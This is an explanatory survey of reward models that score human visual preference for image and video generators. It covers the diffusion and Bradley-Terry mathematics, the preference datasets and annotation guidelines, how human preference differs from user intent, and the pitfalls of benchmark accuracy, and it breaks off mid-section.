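# Reward models of human visual preference for image and video generation: where they fail to generalise, and what this means for following the user's intent

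## How image and video generators work, and how a reward model learns from human choices

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Their ordinary training contains almost no information about what people like, so developers score their outputs with a separate network, called a reward model of visual preference. This model takes a picture or clip, together with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the result. Researchers build one by showing people two outputs for the same prompt, recording which they prefer, and training the network on many thousands of these preference pairs. Developers then use the scores to select the best of several outputs, train generators further and compare generators.

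### From noise to a picture

Most generators in the research on reward models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) begins with a process that gradually mixes random noise into a photograph until nothing of the photograph remains. Adding the noise requires no learning, but a network must learn to reverse the process. It receives a partly noised picture and the current noise level, and estimates what to remove. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, and the layout emerges before the detail. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored unfinished pictures during a 40-step run. Every picture scored badly up to about step 15, and the scores did not generally distinguish good pictures from bad ones until after step 30.

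The flow version has the simplest mathematics, and *PropFly* (2026), a paper that builds on pretrained video models, gives it in compact form. Let $x_0$ be a clip from the training data, $x_1$ random noise of the same size and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. A partly noised clip is a blend of the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The straight line from clip to noise has the direction $x_1 - x_0$, the "velocity". The network $v_\theta$ sees the blend, the value of $t$ and the text $c$, and training minimises its squared error:

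$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

After training, a numerical solver starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the estimated velocity back to $t=0$, producing a clip that was not in the training data. The process is the same for still images, except that $x_0$ is a picture. Older diffusion models estimate the added noise instead of the velocity. *Taming Text-to-Sounding Video Generation via Advanced Modality Condition and Interaction* (2025) presents both losses, which are squared errors against a target already known during training. Lai and colleagues show that the two families of models describe the same gradual change from a distribution of noise to a distribution of data. The difference between them should matter little to a reward model that scores only the finished output.

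The text enters as an additional input, and on its own its pull is often too weak. Developers strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. During training they blank out the prompt in a small share of cases, typically a tenth, so that one network learns to work both with and without text. During generation they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat{v} = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

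The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the velocity. With $\omega=0$ the generator ignores the prompt, and with $\omega=1$ it uses the text as trained. Above 1 it follows the text more closely, but Lai and colleagues note that its outputs are less varied.

### What the pretraining objective leaves out

The loss above contains a clip, a caption and some noise, but no one's opinion of the clip. A generator minimises this loss by reproducing the distribution of its captioned training data, including dull and badly captioned items. Captions teach it to follow prompts, but only to the extent that people mention the relevant things in captions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) gives the example of file size, which captions rarely state, so a user cannot get a small file by asking for one.

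The usual objective approximates the likelihood of the training data, which is the probability the model assigns to it. Black and colleagues point out that most users of a generator care about something else, such as how good the picture looks, and that changing the objective to pursue likelihood more strictly often makes pictures worse. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) explains that likelihood is very sensitive to fine pixel statistics, which viewers hardly notice, while perceived quality depends mostly on the overall structure of the image.

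Xu and colleagues observe that the pretraining data are noisy and differ from the prompts that users write. They link this to familiar faults in generated images, including wrong numbers of objects, attributes on the wrong object, distorted limbs, and styles that most people dislike.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that people can prefer images that match the data less closely. The researchers ran a web application where people typed their own prompts and chose between two pictures. For an early version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3, although high scales worsen the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They also compared nine models on 100 photo captions.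 The ranking by FID correlated with the human ranking at −0.90, so people tended to like the models closer to real photographs less. Nine models is a small sample and the raters were the researchers' friends and colleagues, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but such a negative correlation is still striking.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $r(x, c)$ for the score that a reward model gives to output $x$ under prompt $c$. People do not supply such numbers. They supply choices, and something has to connect the two. Nearly all reward models in this field use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output is a logistic function of the score difference. In the notation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*,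 with $x_w$ for the output people preferred and $x_l$ for the other:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scored output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The gap therefore measures how reliably people would choose one output over the other, not how much better it is. A small blemish that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a bold difference in style that people disagree about.

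Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the reward model scores picture A 2 points higher than picture B. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B. Lai and colleagues derive the size of the resulting correction, which is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Here it is 0.12 when the prediction was right and 0.88 when it was wrong. Training therefore corrects the model most on pairs it gets wrong, and some of these are pairs where the annotator made a mistake or had unusual taste.

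Some papers write the loss differently. Kirstain and colleagues turn the two scores into a pair of probabilities and minimise their divergence from the human label. This form also handles ties, by setting the target to one half for each picture so that the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two forms are the same for pairs with a clear winner, where both reduce to $\log(1 + e^{\,r(x_l,c) - r(x_w,c)})$.

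The formula uses only the difference between two scores under the same prompt. Adding any function $b(c)$ of the prompt alone to every score leaves these differences unchanged, and so leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged too. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer one such version of the reward model to another. If a picture of a dog scores 5 and a picture of a crowded market scores 3 under their own prompts, the dog picture may be better, or $b(c)$ may be higher for dog prompts.

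Reward models also have no common zero or unit. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image generator from 2022, averages about 27 on the scale of *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), where twenty generators all score between 23 and 29. It averages −0.24 on the scale of Ma and colleagues, where the best generators exceed 10. The 73% rule may not hold for published scores either. The HPSv2 training code divides the raw match between picture and prompt by a learned constant, but the published score is the raw match times 100, so a published gap of 1 corresponds to 73% only if that constant is 0.01.

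Two generators can still be compared by their average scores on the same list of prompts, because both averages include the same offsets, which cancel. With a rule such as "keep every picture that scores above 5", the offsets don't cancel and can change which pictures are kept.

### Three ways to build the scoring network

The formula leaves open what kind of network computes $r(x,c)$. Until 2024 the usual answer was to fine-tune a small model that already matched images with text. CLIP, the most common base, has one encoder that turns the prompt into a list of numbers and another that does the same for the picture. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their users' choices, multiplies the two lists together and scales the result:

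$$r(x,c) = E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot T$$

This approach compresses the image and the prompt separately and combines them only in that final multiplication. It needs very little compute, and the fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Xu and colleagues built their model on BLIP, which combines image and text features through attention layers before a small network produces the score. In their tests this beat CLIP by about two percentage points, but the model overfitted quickly and they had to freeze part of it.

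A more recent design takes a vision-language model (VLM), a much larger network that reads images and text and normally answers in words, and adds a scoring head, a few extra layers that output a number instead. HPSv3 does this with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its head gives a mean and a spread for each image's score, and HPSv3 predicts the preference by averaging the logistic formula over the possible scores of both images. Ma and colleagues introduced the spread to reduce the effect of unreliable labels, but it raised accuracy on their own test pairs only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The choice of base model made a much larger difference. CLIP reached 63.5% under the same training conditions, and a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%.

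Another option is to use the VLM's answers without changing the model. Su and colleagues ask "Is this a good image of:", followed by the prompt, and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. They also tried fine-tuning that probability with the Bradley-Terry loss, but it fitted human preferences about two percentage points worse than a scoring head. This may be partly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 1 and the predicted preference can never exceed 73%, however obvious the choice.

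*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids that ceiling in its main version by giving the VLM two images at once. The model, built in sizes from one to 26 billion parameters, answers whether one image is better than the other, which serves as a reference, and the probability of "yes" is the reward. Because this score depends on the reference image, it is a different kind of quantity from $r(x,c)$. *RewardDance* also trains the model to write out its reasons, using examples produced by a stronger model. When the score is used to train a generator, however, the verdict comes before the reasons to save time. Training on explanations can still influence the verdicts, but the model fixes its verdict on each picture before it writes any explanation.

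### From ImageReward to HPSv3

The first three reward models below date from 2023, in the period up to 2024 when CLIP and BLIP were the standard base models. They are no longer current but remain the usual points of comparison.

| Reward model | Published by | Human choices | Who chose | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Xu and colleagues | 136,892 | Recruited annotators | BLIP |
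| PickScore (2023) | Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 | Users of a web application | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | Wu and colleagues | 798,090 | 57 contractors | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million | Recruited annotators; Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL-7B |

Preference datasets have grown, but their comparison counts overstate how many separate judgments people made. For HPSv2's training set, one annotator ranked four images for each prompt, and each ranking yields six pairs, so the 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings. ImageReward's annotators ranked between four and nine images at a time, which gives about 15 pairs per prompt. In the web application used to collect PickScore's training data, the preferred image stayed on the screen and a new one replaced the other, so consecutive pairs often share an image.

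The older datasets also differ in which pictures they contain. Wu and colleagues criticised earlier collections for relying mainly on Stable Diffusion and its variants, and drew HPSv2's training images from four generators and real photographs. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added newer generators and high-quality photographs, but they also reused older data. They trained the model on roughly 1.5 million pairs, 47% of which came from earlier datasets: 250,000 from HPSv2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward. Pick-a-Pic is also still used on its own. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits individual reward models to the recorded choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

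## What a human preference label records, and how it differs from intent

A preference label records a prompt, two pictures and someone's choice between them, but not the reason for the choice. People may choose a picture because they find it more attractive regardless of the prompt (general appeal), or because they think it shows more of the objects, attributes, counts, positions and style the prompt asks for (prompt adherence). They may also choose it because they know it is closer to what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. That person's intent includes what the prompt only implies and what it leaves open.

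Suppose a user asks for a blurry, badly lit photo of a birthday party, perhaps for a film scene set in 2005. One image is a dark, smeared snapshot and the other is sharp and warmly lit. An annotator who did not write the prompt picks the sharp one. That choice is fine as a record of general appeal but wrong as a judgment of adherence, since the prompt asked for blur. It is almost certainly wrong about intent too, although intent and adherence can differ even in this example. If the film's audience must recognise a particular child, a picture too blurred to show the child's face follows the prompt but still fails the user.

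Most of the time appeal, adherence and intent agree. Someone who types "a cat" probably wants a sharp, well-lit cat. ImageReward (Xu et al.) notes that many real prompts include phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which users add to get better-looking pictures. General appeal is therefore a sensible guess at the unstated part of a request, but a bad one when the user wants something that most people would not choose. The label does not record which case applies.

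### What researchers asked annotators to judge

For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", considering both image quality and the match with the prompt. Annotators were to rank a more attractive picture above one with severe distortion and blurriness, even if the blurry one matched the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when the pictures were about equally attractive. In one worked example, the prompt is a cat with two horns, and a picture with elf ears in place of the horns ranks above one with structural faults, repeated parts and blur.

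This rule makes sense when blur is accidental, as it usually was with the generators of the time. For the birthday photo, it favours the sharp picture.

Annotators might never have seen a request for a "blurry, badly lit" image. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed by users, and Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these before any images were generated. They told it to remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, such as "resolution, sharpness, light, image quality". They did this because 28.5% of the prompts contained "artstation", the name of an art website, and many contradicted themselves, which could confuse annotators. But the cleaning also removed real requests. A prompt for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting became a request for a regal depiction of her, with no mention of paint.

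Xu and colleagues came closer to asking about intent. Their annotators rated each picture from 1 to 7 for alignment with the text, for fidelity and overall, ticked boxes for specific problems, and then ranked the pictures. Fidelity means that things have the right shape and features; for example, Spider-Man should have two legs. Besides alignment and fidelity, there was a third criterion, harmlessness, which covers violent, sexual, prejudiced or distressing content. For the overall rating, annotators imagined giving the text to an AI assistant and getting the picture back. The guidance for confusing prompts was to infer what the user meant.

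Even so, the guidance ranked fidelity and harmlessness above alignment "for most tasks", except when an image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse in other respects. Annotators could also tick a box for the problem "Too blurred to see objects". Under this guidance, they could rate the birthday photo well or badly, depending on whether they saw the blur as a fault or as what the user asked for.

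Ma and colleagues list prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and overall coherence as the criteria for HPSv3. The short instruction they gave annotators focuses more on appearance, mentioning fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, with a tip not to "only consider the text and image correlation". Because HPSv3's training data also include the three older datasets, the model learns from answers to several different questions as if all the annotators had been asked the same one.

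### When the person choosing wrote the prompt

Kirstain and colleagues gave Pick-a-Pic's users no such guidelines, and the users judged pictures made from their own prompts. They knew what they wanted, including the parts they had not written down. The user who asked for the blurred party photo would presumably choose it.

Kirstain and colleagues also measured how well outsiders can guess such choices. A guess earns half a point when only the user or only the guesser calls a tie, so random answers score 56.8% instead of 50%. Outsiders scored 68.0%, about a quarter of the way from random guessing to perfect agreement. PickScore scored 70.5%, a small lead for a test set of 500 pairs. Kirstain and colleagues stress that the outsiders did not know the user's context, idea or motivation. This is a plausible explanation for their low score, but some of the users' choices must also have been close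 to arbitrary. Having users judge the same pairs twice would help to separate the two explanations.

Even a user's own choice records intent imperfectly. People change their minds when they see something pretty, and may choose a picture that ignores much of what they typed. The reward model also receives only the prompt and the picture, so training can only average anything a user wanted but did not type with what other users wanted from similar prompts.

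### Filtering out disagreement

Researchers usually treat disagreement between annotators as a quality problem, and Ma and colleagues filtered for agreement more strictly than most. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs, with 80% agreement. To qualify, an annotator had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% were used for training. This confidence can be higher than the share of votes. For example, one pair on which eight of nine annotators agreed has a confidence of 98%. The team also trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set and used it to choose which of the older HPSv2 pairs to keep.

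Most of the annotators (88.95%) were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because people of that age know current trends and reflect the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". It is less of an advantage for users who are much older or don't care about fashion.

There is a good case for filtering, because annotators make mistakes and some hurry. In one published example, the fastest answer took 0.945 seconds, hardly enough to read a prompt and compare two pictures. The Bradley-Terry loss makes its largest corrections on pairs the model ranks opposite to the label, so bad labels do real damage. HPSv3 did better with the final training mixture than with any single older dataset, for example 72.8% against 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs. But the mixture was also more varied, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

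A filter based on agreement cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with different taste. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their dataset's documentation that it is usually hard to tell which of the two explains a disagreement. By a rough calculation that assumes independent answers and a single attempt, the entry test would reject 99.4% of people who click at random, but also 76% of careful people who share the accepted taste on only 70% of pairs. Wu and colleagues were less strict and could still hire an annotator with a low test score who explained the choices well.

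The confidence filter also changes what the scores can mean. If a share $q$ of people prefers picture A to picture B, and training uses their individual votes, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of

$$r(A,c) - r(B,c) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A 70–30 split gives a reward gap of 0.85, and a 95–5 split gives 2.94. If researchers remove the contested pairs and record only the winner of each clear one, the model gets no direct evidence about where the gap should be small and has to extrapolate from the clear pairs. The clear pairs probably involve things like deformed hands, and the contested ones differences of style, where it matters most who is asking.

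Agreement between annotators depends heavily on which pictures they compare, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a dataset has better labels. In HPSv2's test set, annotators agreed 65% of the time when choosing between two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93% of the time when choosing between the newer version and GLIDE, a much weaker generator. A dataset with larger differences in quality will show more agreement even with the same annotators. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their dataset and 59.9% for HPSv2's, and take this as evidence of better construction, but larger differences in quality between the pictures could also produce that gap.

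### Separate labels for separate qualities

One response is to ask annotators for more than a single verdict. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three annotators rate each pair for aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment and overall preference. The aesthetics label includes clarity, and the detail label counts a blurry overall view as a fault. Semantic alignment covers whether the picture matches the description, with nothing missing or superfluous. In the birthday case, the sharp picture should win on aesthetics and detail but lose on alignment, so the separate labels would show a conflict that the overall label hides.

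Their reward model, MPS, adds a mask to CLIP that hides the prompt words unrelated to the quality in question. The pair accuracies on their own test set are:

| Scoring model | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

PickScore, which was trained on overall preferences, predicts overall choices better than plain CLIP does, but it predicts choices about prompt alignment much worse than CLIP, as expected if overall preference is a poor substitute for alignment. I would not rely on the exact baselines, though.

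 The figures for HPSv2 and its predecessor, two different models, are almost identical in every column, which suggests a reporting error.

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) found a similar separation with a different method. More than 40 AI researchers rated pairs of pictures overall and on six attributes. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Compositional correctness, which covers the positions and directions a prompt specifies, did correlate with the overall rating, so the result does not show that the prompt was irrelevant. Object adherence may have mattered little because both pictures often contained the right objects.

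Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, split the verdict much more finely. A VLM answers 61 yes-or-no questions about a picture, and the score is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}], \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Anyone can inspect the weights to see what drives a score, which is an improvement on a single opaque number. But only one of the 61 questions is about the prompt. Others are about whether the picture is very clear, not blurry and brightly coloured. The researchers fitted the weights to 44,000 pooled preference pairs, so the weights are the same for every user and every prompt. They also set negative weights to zero, because they attributed these to correlations between the answers. As a result, blur can lower a picture's score but never raise it, except through the one question about the prompt.

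Separate scores do allow more careful use of the data. The same team tried training a generator only on pairs in which one output was at least as good as the other on every dimension. This rule excludes, for example, a pair made up of a sharp picture that ignores the prompt and a blurred one that follows it. With the video generator CogVideoX, selecting pairs by total score lowered the alignment score from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. These scores came from VisionReward itself, so they are weak evidence of what people would see.

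*HPSv3++*, which extends HPSv3, comes with 95,000 labels for text-following and 117,000 for aesthetics. Both pictures in every pair come from one recent model, Qwen-Image, so annotators could not simply favour the stronger generator. The filtering was again severe, cutting the text-following labels from 145,000 to 95,000. The researchers discarded a human label when both a VLM and HPSv3 favoured the other picture. Losing a third of the labels is a lot for a rule meant to catch obvious errors, and HPSv3, which models overall preference, is an odd choice for checking whether a picture follows its text. Even a clean text-following label would measure adherence to what the prompt states, not the user's intent.

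### Reward models for individual users

The other response is to keep the disagreement and model it. *Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, gives each Pick-a-Pic user $u$ a separate reward:

$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u^{\top} s(c,x), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u$$

Here $s(c,x)$ is a list of 50 scores, the same for every user, derived from about 512 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. The weights $\lambda_u$ combine the average taste $G$ with the user's own deviation $b_u$, and the method fits them to that user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small when there is little evidence for it.

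Weights fitted to each user's past choices predicted about 77% of choices on 50 held-out pairs for each of 631 users, compared with about 70% when all users shared the same weights. This is the best evidence here that disagreement is more than noise, because fitting weights to one person's past choices would not help predict their later ones if users differed only through carelessness.

The size of the gain is less certain. These were heavy users, each with more than 60 recorded pairs, and 390 of them had more than 110. Consecutive pairs often share a prompt and a picture, so unless the training and test split keeps them together, some of the gain may come from learning what a user wanted from one prompt rather than the user's lasting taste.

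The researchers also used the personal rewards to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, working from a profile of each user's earlier choices, picked the personalised pictures over the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. PickScore and three other general measures showed no consistent advantage for the personalised pictures. This fits the idea that the method changed style to suit the person without raising general appeal, but the users did not judge the pictures themselves, and only they could confirm that they liked them.

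A personal reward also describes what someone usually likes, which may not be what they want from a particular request. The scores $s(c,x)$ depend on the prompt, but the weights $\lambda_u$ are the same for every prompt. If the user who asks for the blurred party photo has spent months choosing crisp, colourful pictures, the fitted weights will tend to give a higher reward to the sharp image, which the annotator also chose.

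## What accuracy on preference benchmarks measures

Researchers test a reward model on human choices that they kept out of its training. The usual measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. HPSv3 gets 60% on one current benchmark and 81% on another.

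### Ratings and leaderboards

Some benchmarks use ratings instead of pairs. In *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated generated clips from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match with the prompt and physical plausibility. The paper's reward model matched the human rating exactly 44% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. The within-one-point measure is lenient, because a scorer that always answered 3 would meet it on every clip rated 2, 3 or 4.

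Developers also compare a reward model's ranking of whole generators with a public leaderboard. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, describe a website where users type a prompt, see outputs from two unnamed generators and vote. The votes give each generator $i$ an Elo rating $R_i$, which predicts how often it wins:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model in different units, where about 174 Elo points equal one point of reward. In October 2024, Playground v2.5 led the image leaderboard with 1122 points, followed by FLUX.1-dev with 1114. An 8-point gap means an expected win rate of 51%, and the confidence interval for FLUX.1-dev extended more than 40 points in each direction, so the votes were not enough to determine which model was better.

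Researchers check a reward model against such a leaderboard by averaging its scores for each generator and computing a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when they are opposite. This test is lenient because averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of the errors on single outputs, so a reward model only slightly better than guessing on individual pairs can still rank the generators correctly.

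### Where models stand on the image benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is probably the hardest of the general image benchmarks. Its text-to-image part (MMRB2) has 1,000 pairs of pictures, with prompts from five existing test sets and pictures from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Annotators rated how well each picture followed the "explicit and implicit" instructions and how good it looked, then gave an overall preference. The label depends only on the overall preference, so it again mixes prompt adherence with general appeal.

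GenAI-Bench consists of cleaned votes from GenAI Arena, with about 1,700 image pairs. Its pictures come from older open generators such as Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt, and the voters wrote their own prompts. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, found mismatched images and wrong labels in it. They had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with each other and with the original vote. They then tested a range of models on MMRB2, on GenAI-Bench and on this verified subset:

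| Scorer | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | Verified subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| RubricRM-9B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 69.2% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv2 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |

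UnifiedReward-Flex and RubricRM are VLMs trained as reward models, and they adapt their criteria to the prompt. General-purpose VLMs newer than the three in the table may score higher.

PickScore, a reward model from 2023, beats GPT-5.4 by about six points on GenAI-Bench and loses to it by about ten on MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest distribution shift as one reason older reward models do badly on MMRB2, since they learned from the images of much weaker generators. The benchmarks also pair images differently. GenAI-Bench compares pictures from different generators, while in 57% of MMRB2's pairs both pictures come from the same generator.

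Small differences in these tables mean little, because with 1,000 pairs the sampling error alone is almost three points either way. How researchers prompt a judge can matter more. For example, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, report 55.1% for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on GenAI-Bench, while Kan and colleagues report 63.3%.

None of these figures covers safety or social bias. *MJ-Bench* (2024) tests a judge on each of these separately, alongside prompt alignment and visual artifacts, which is sensible because a judge could predict overall preferences well and still give high scores to harmful or stereotyped pictures. He et al. tested VideoScore2 on MJ-Bench-Video, which has labels for five aspects of a clip, but they used only the three that matched their model's own scores and left out safety and bias.

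### Human agreement as a ceiling

Hu and colleagues compare Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% accuracy on MMRB2 with 95.3% agreement among the annotators. Part of this gap comes from how they selected the pairs. Nine VLM judges first compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs for which at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. This lowers the VLMs' accuracy by removing pairs they find easy. Three annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped those with widely differing ratings, an average near the middle of the scale or a tied majority. About half remained. Dropping these pairs, which people find hard, raises human agreement.

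The selection may also affect comparisons between judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine, so the filter removed many pairs that they probably got right. Gemini 3 Pro was not one of the nine, which may explain a little of its four-point lead over both.

Even a perfect reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy when people disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefers picture A. If the label is one person's vote, the best scorer chooses the majority's favourite and is right with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. Two people agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. With $q=0.8$, the best scorer is right 80% of the time, but two people agree only 68% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict someone's choice better than the average person can, without detecting anything that people miss. This may partly explain why PickScore predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices slightly better than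 outsiders did. If the label is instead the majority of three votes, the best scorer in this example is right about 90% of the time.

Researchers rarely know $q$ for each pair, but they often know the average agreement $a$ between two people. If the votes are independent, the highest possible accuracy $C$ against single votes lies in the range

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2a-1}$$

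*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where this range is low. Raters compared clips from three versions of one video generator, each trained further with a different reward model, and agreed 59.4% of the time across three rounds. By the formula, no scorer could expect more than about 72% accuracy against single votes on such pairs. An accuracy of 70% would be excellent there but poor on pairs where one clip is obviously broken.

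The relabelling by Kan and colleagues raised almost every model's score by 7 to 11 points. Some of the models' apparent errors on the original benchmark must have been errors in the labels. But requiring all three experts to agree also selects easier pairs, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

### Ties

People often find two outputs equally good, and benchmarks differ in how they treat these ties. Excluding ties removes about a fifth of the pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, which *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced together with a reward model called VideoReward. The paper describes about 26,500 pairs from 12 generators and 420 prompts, while the version without ties that Li and colleagues use has 20,997 pairs.

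He and colleagues report accuracy with and without these pairs. When they include them, a scorer gets a tied pair right only if its two scores differ by at most 5% of its score range. On overall preference, ImageReward's accuracy is 47.1% with ties and 58.6% without, and VideoReward's is 59.7% and 73.7%. In both cases the lower figure is about four fifths of the higher one, roughly what we would expect if the scorer got nearly every tie wrong. Because ties add a third possible answer, ImageReward's 47.1% does not mean that it is worse than a coin toss.

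Including or excluding ties can also reverse a ranking. UnifiedReward, an earlier relative of the Flex model, is ahead of VideoScore2 with ties (53.3% against 51.5%) but behind without them (58.8% against 63.7%). On visual quality, an older model, VideoScore v1.1, ranks second with ties at 47.4%, but gets only 30.8% without them. It presumably gives many pairs nearly equal scores, which counts as correct only when people also saw no difference.

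Accuracy "without ties" can mean two things, because the scorer can also produce ties. On overall preference in VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding human ties, He and colleagues report 40.2% for VideoScore v1.1 and Li and colleagues report 57.4%, probably because the first team counts the scorer's ties as errors and the second leaves them out. On Li and colleagues' own benchmark, VisionReward gives both videos the same score in 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh of nine reward models when these ties count as errors and second when they are left out. Giving half a point for each tie, which is the same on average as breaking ties at random, would raise its accuracy from 58.0% with ties as errors to about 68.5%. That seems the fairest rule when people did have a preference, since a tie doesn't help in choosing an output but isn't a wrong choice either.

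GenAI Arena has a fourth voting option, "both are bad". In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested the VLM GPT-4o against all the votes, and it matched 49.2% of them on average across images, image edits and videos. Random guessing among four options would match 25%, so this figure isn't comparable with the newer ones, for which Kan and colleagues removed ties and "both are bad" votes.

Removing "both are bad" votes makes pair accuracy easier to compute but loses information about intent. Such a vote means that neither output satisfied the person who wrote the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot use it, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. A reward model can therefore do very well on the remaining pairs and still not indicate when a generator has failed completely.

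### Predicting the winner without seeing the videos

Preference benchmarks usually compare generators of very different quality. In VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. Li and colleagues tested how many labels they could predict from the names of the two generators alone. They split each benchmark into five parts. For each pair in one part, they chose the generator that had beaten the other more often in the remaining four.

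| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

Using the names alone gives higher accuracy than VideoReward on all three benchmarks, and higher accuracy than every reward model on VBench-2.0. Two versions of UnifiedReward are clearly more accurate than the names on GenAI-Bench, and one of them matches the names on VideoGen-RewardBench.

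The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reward models, because the predictor learns from the benchmark's own labels which generators tend to win there, and a reward model doesn't have this information. An excellent judge who watched every clip would also choose Kling 1.5 most of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models work by recognising generators, but it shows that a model could get a competitive score this way and that the overall accuracy would not reveal it.

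There is some evidence that VideoReward relies on this shortcut. VBench-2.0 includes two generators that were absent from VideoReward's training data. Li and colleagues compared how often each generator wins according to people and according to VideoReward's scores:

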